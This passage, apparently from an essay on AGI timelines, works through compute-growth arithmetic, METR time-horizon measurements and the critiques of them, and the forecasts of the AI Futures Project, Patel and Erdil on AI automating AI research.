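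log F ÷ log g years.

With tenfold growth, a factor of 2²⁰ (about a million) adds six years, and a factor of 2²⁰⁰ adds 60.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Delay if the requirement is 1,000 times larger | 2²⁰ times larger | 2²⁰⁰ times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (near the recent rate) | 3 years | 6 years | 60 years |
| 3.6 times (near Cotra's forecast) | 5 years | 11 years | 108 years |
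| 1.4 times (cheaper chips alone) | 21 years | 41 years | 412 years |

The last column is only arithmetic, because such growth could not continue for so long. Better algorithms account for about a factor of three in the recent annual growth. Sixty years at that rate would make algorithms 4 × 10²⁸ times as efficient, which would reduce a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP to less than one operation. A forecaster who thinks the search needs 200 more bits than our computing power allows should therefore expect it to fail, unless somebody finds a way to supply most of those bits.

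Whether learning takes exponential or polynomial time matters far more to a forecast than many disputes about the brain. Estimates from counting the brain's signals range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is only four years of growth if effective compute increases tenfold a year. If learning takes exponential time, the compute required can easily be hundreds of doublings out of reach. The fourth premise also matters far more than those disputes. If a learned model of the hypotheses shortens the code for a solution by 20 bits, it brings the date forward by about six years at the same rate of growth.

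All of these delays depend on the growth rate. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, a forecast that gets the requirement wrong by a factor of 1,000 will be off by three years. If that rate continues and the requirement is 12 orders of magnitude away, a forecast that assumes 3.6-fold growth will be almost ten years too late.

We may also already have enough computing power. Byrnes thinks the brain uses a much more efficient learning method, which somebody will eventually discover, and this implies that the right program could run on current hardware. Hardware growth would then be little help in predicting when general intelligence will arrive, because the delay would depend on how long people, or AI systems, take to find the method.

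### Measuring the length of tasks

Nobody can measure the requirement directly, so many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model,

p = σ((log h − log t) × β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β controls how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and β is 1 (with natural logarithms), the model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

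METR's original 2025 study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

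A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* had reported the same rate earlier in the year, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning had started with a very small share of the compute budget, so companies could increase the compute they used for it much faster than the total budget. They can't keep doing this once the share is large.

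Estimates of these horizons are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says her median forecast in January was that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she decided her forecast was much too low. But the 95 per cent interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The 27 hours METR measured in November is close to her January median, although METR used different tasks.

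The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent when the analysis allows for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at METR's rate that would shift a forecast by only about four months. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. The check could not test for this bias, which could change the doubling time itself.

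However, the same proportional increase in the time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons was easier than it looked, but for longer tasks, which matter more now, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed.

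### Is the growth exponential?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that the data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

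This comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising the error in the horizons, whereas METR minimised the error in the logarithms of the horizons, which gives the short early horizons as much influence as the long recent ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

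They also give a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a system's horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The product can look exponential for years if one technology levels off while the next is still rising. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth ends soon after the latest technology matures, unless another breakthrough replaces it.

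Later data contradict the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which this one had reached by June 2025. The longest horizon at that time was less than the five hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 later that year, so the curve should level off below ten hours. METR's November figure is 27 hours, though it was measured on new tasks.

The two-part model is harder to refute. After June 2026 its reasoning part can at most double, so another year of tenfold growth would far exceed its forecast. But Ge and colleagues could then attribute the growth to a new breakthrough, which their model cannot predict. The model is most useful as a reminder that extrapolating METR's trend means assuming more breakthroughs.

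Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports the idea that reasoning models sped up AI progress, since improvement on several measures of ability accelerated around their release in 2024. These measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked for reinforcement learning. Progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

### Tasks without a score

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

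Ramez Naam, who had earlier argued that minds get harder to design faster than they get smarter, thinks the problem is much wider. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. For real work, OpenAI's data implied a horizon of about 12 minutes and Google's about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated figure was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

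Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own 27 hours is a 50 per cent horizon, and an 80 per cent horizon is always shorter. If it is a quarter as long, as in the example above, it is about seven hours, or 34 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also discusses three replies from critics: the index behind the extrapolation may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

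A 133-fold gap is about seven doublings, which would take only two years at METR's rate. Naam's more important claim is therefore that horizons on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. If that continues, the gap will widen, and forecasts based on benchmarks will be too early by far more than two years. Five months is a short time for estimating a trend, but the companies could settle the question by publishing the same figures regularly.

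### AI that speeds up AI research

The shortest current forecasts depend on AI doing AI research. Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of this acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing.

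Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The report nevertheless changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated during 2027. The group uses three milestones:

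- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that would make a company prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task.

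The group's dates have moved in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster growth in time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

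That second change shows how much the model relied on a guess. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, measured as the gain above normal speed. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today and this gain of 0.5 doubles every six months, programmers will be 2, 3 and 5 times as fast after 6, 12 and 18 months.

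In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They calculated from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive earlier forecast had put the chance of this happening so soon at less than 4 per cent.

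The group used several methods to reach its new dates. One extrapolates "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them, and gives mid-2028. A third keeps only the runs of the group's older model that match METR's estimate, and gives February 2027. These methods all depend heavily on figures from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group says that it published quickly and that the modelling may contain errors.

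### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in November. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. It solved the problem by persistently combining known ideas, without having to invent new fields. He thinks this approach is even more valuable in AI research, because companies want training methods that work and care little about theory. He adds that Claude led more than 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from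 under 1 per cent in February.

The analogy is strongest where AI research has a good verifier. Anyone can train a small network with a new method and measure its error, but this takes far more compute than checking most proofs, and a method that works on a small network may fail on a large one. In the later *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are at work. His forecast therefore assumes that automated researchers will be able to give models these abilities.

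*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving AI with a fixed supply of computers and roughly fixed data. Each improvement would make the next easier to find, and the process would continue for many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence that this will happen. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated soon, probably in 2027, and thinks that weaknesses such as needing too much data would then disappear quickly.

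### If investment in compute slows

Effective compute has grown recently because each year physical compute increases about 3.6 times and algorithms become about three times as efficient. If spending stopped growing and only cheaper chips added compute, physical compute would grow about 1.4 times a year and effective compute about 4.2 times. A tenfold increase in effective compute would then take 1.6 years instead of one. It would probably take even longer, because many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale.

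This would matter more for some forecasts than for others. The entries in the last column are inferences from each forecast's argument, because some forecasters did not address the question.

| Forecast | Depends mainly on | Effect of slower investment |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model with Crox's figures: AGI in 2030 | More hardware and better algorithms | Later, by more than half of the remaining time |
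| Extrapolated time horizons | More reinforcement learning and continuing breakthroughs | Slower doubling |
| AI Futures Project: Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | AI doing AI research | Little, if the speed-up continues |
| Patel: best-expert AI in every field by 2030 | AI doing AI research | Moderate, because there is more time for a slowdown to matter |
| Erdil: full automation, median 2040 | More than software alone | Probably later |
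| Byrnes: a much cheaper learning method, no date | Cheaper search | Little, unless finding the method takes many large experiments |

Even a software-only singularity needs compute for experiments. Suppose a company has enough compute to test 1,000 ideas a month, and one in 1,000 works. If AI writes code ten times as fast, the company still gets one success a month, because compute limits the number of tests. It would get ten if AI chose ideas well enough for one in 100 to work. With a fixed supply of computers, progress can speed up only if AI gets better at choosing what to test or finds tests that need less compute.
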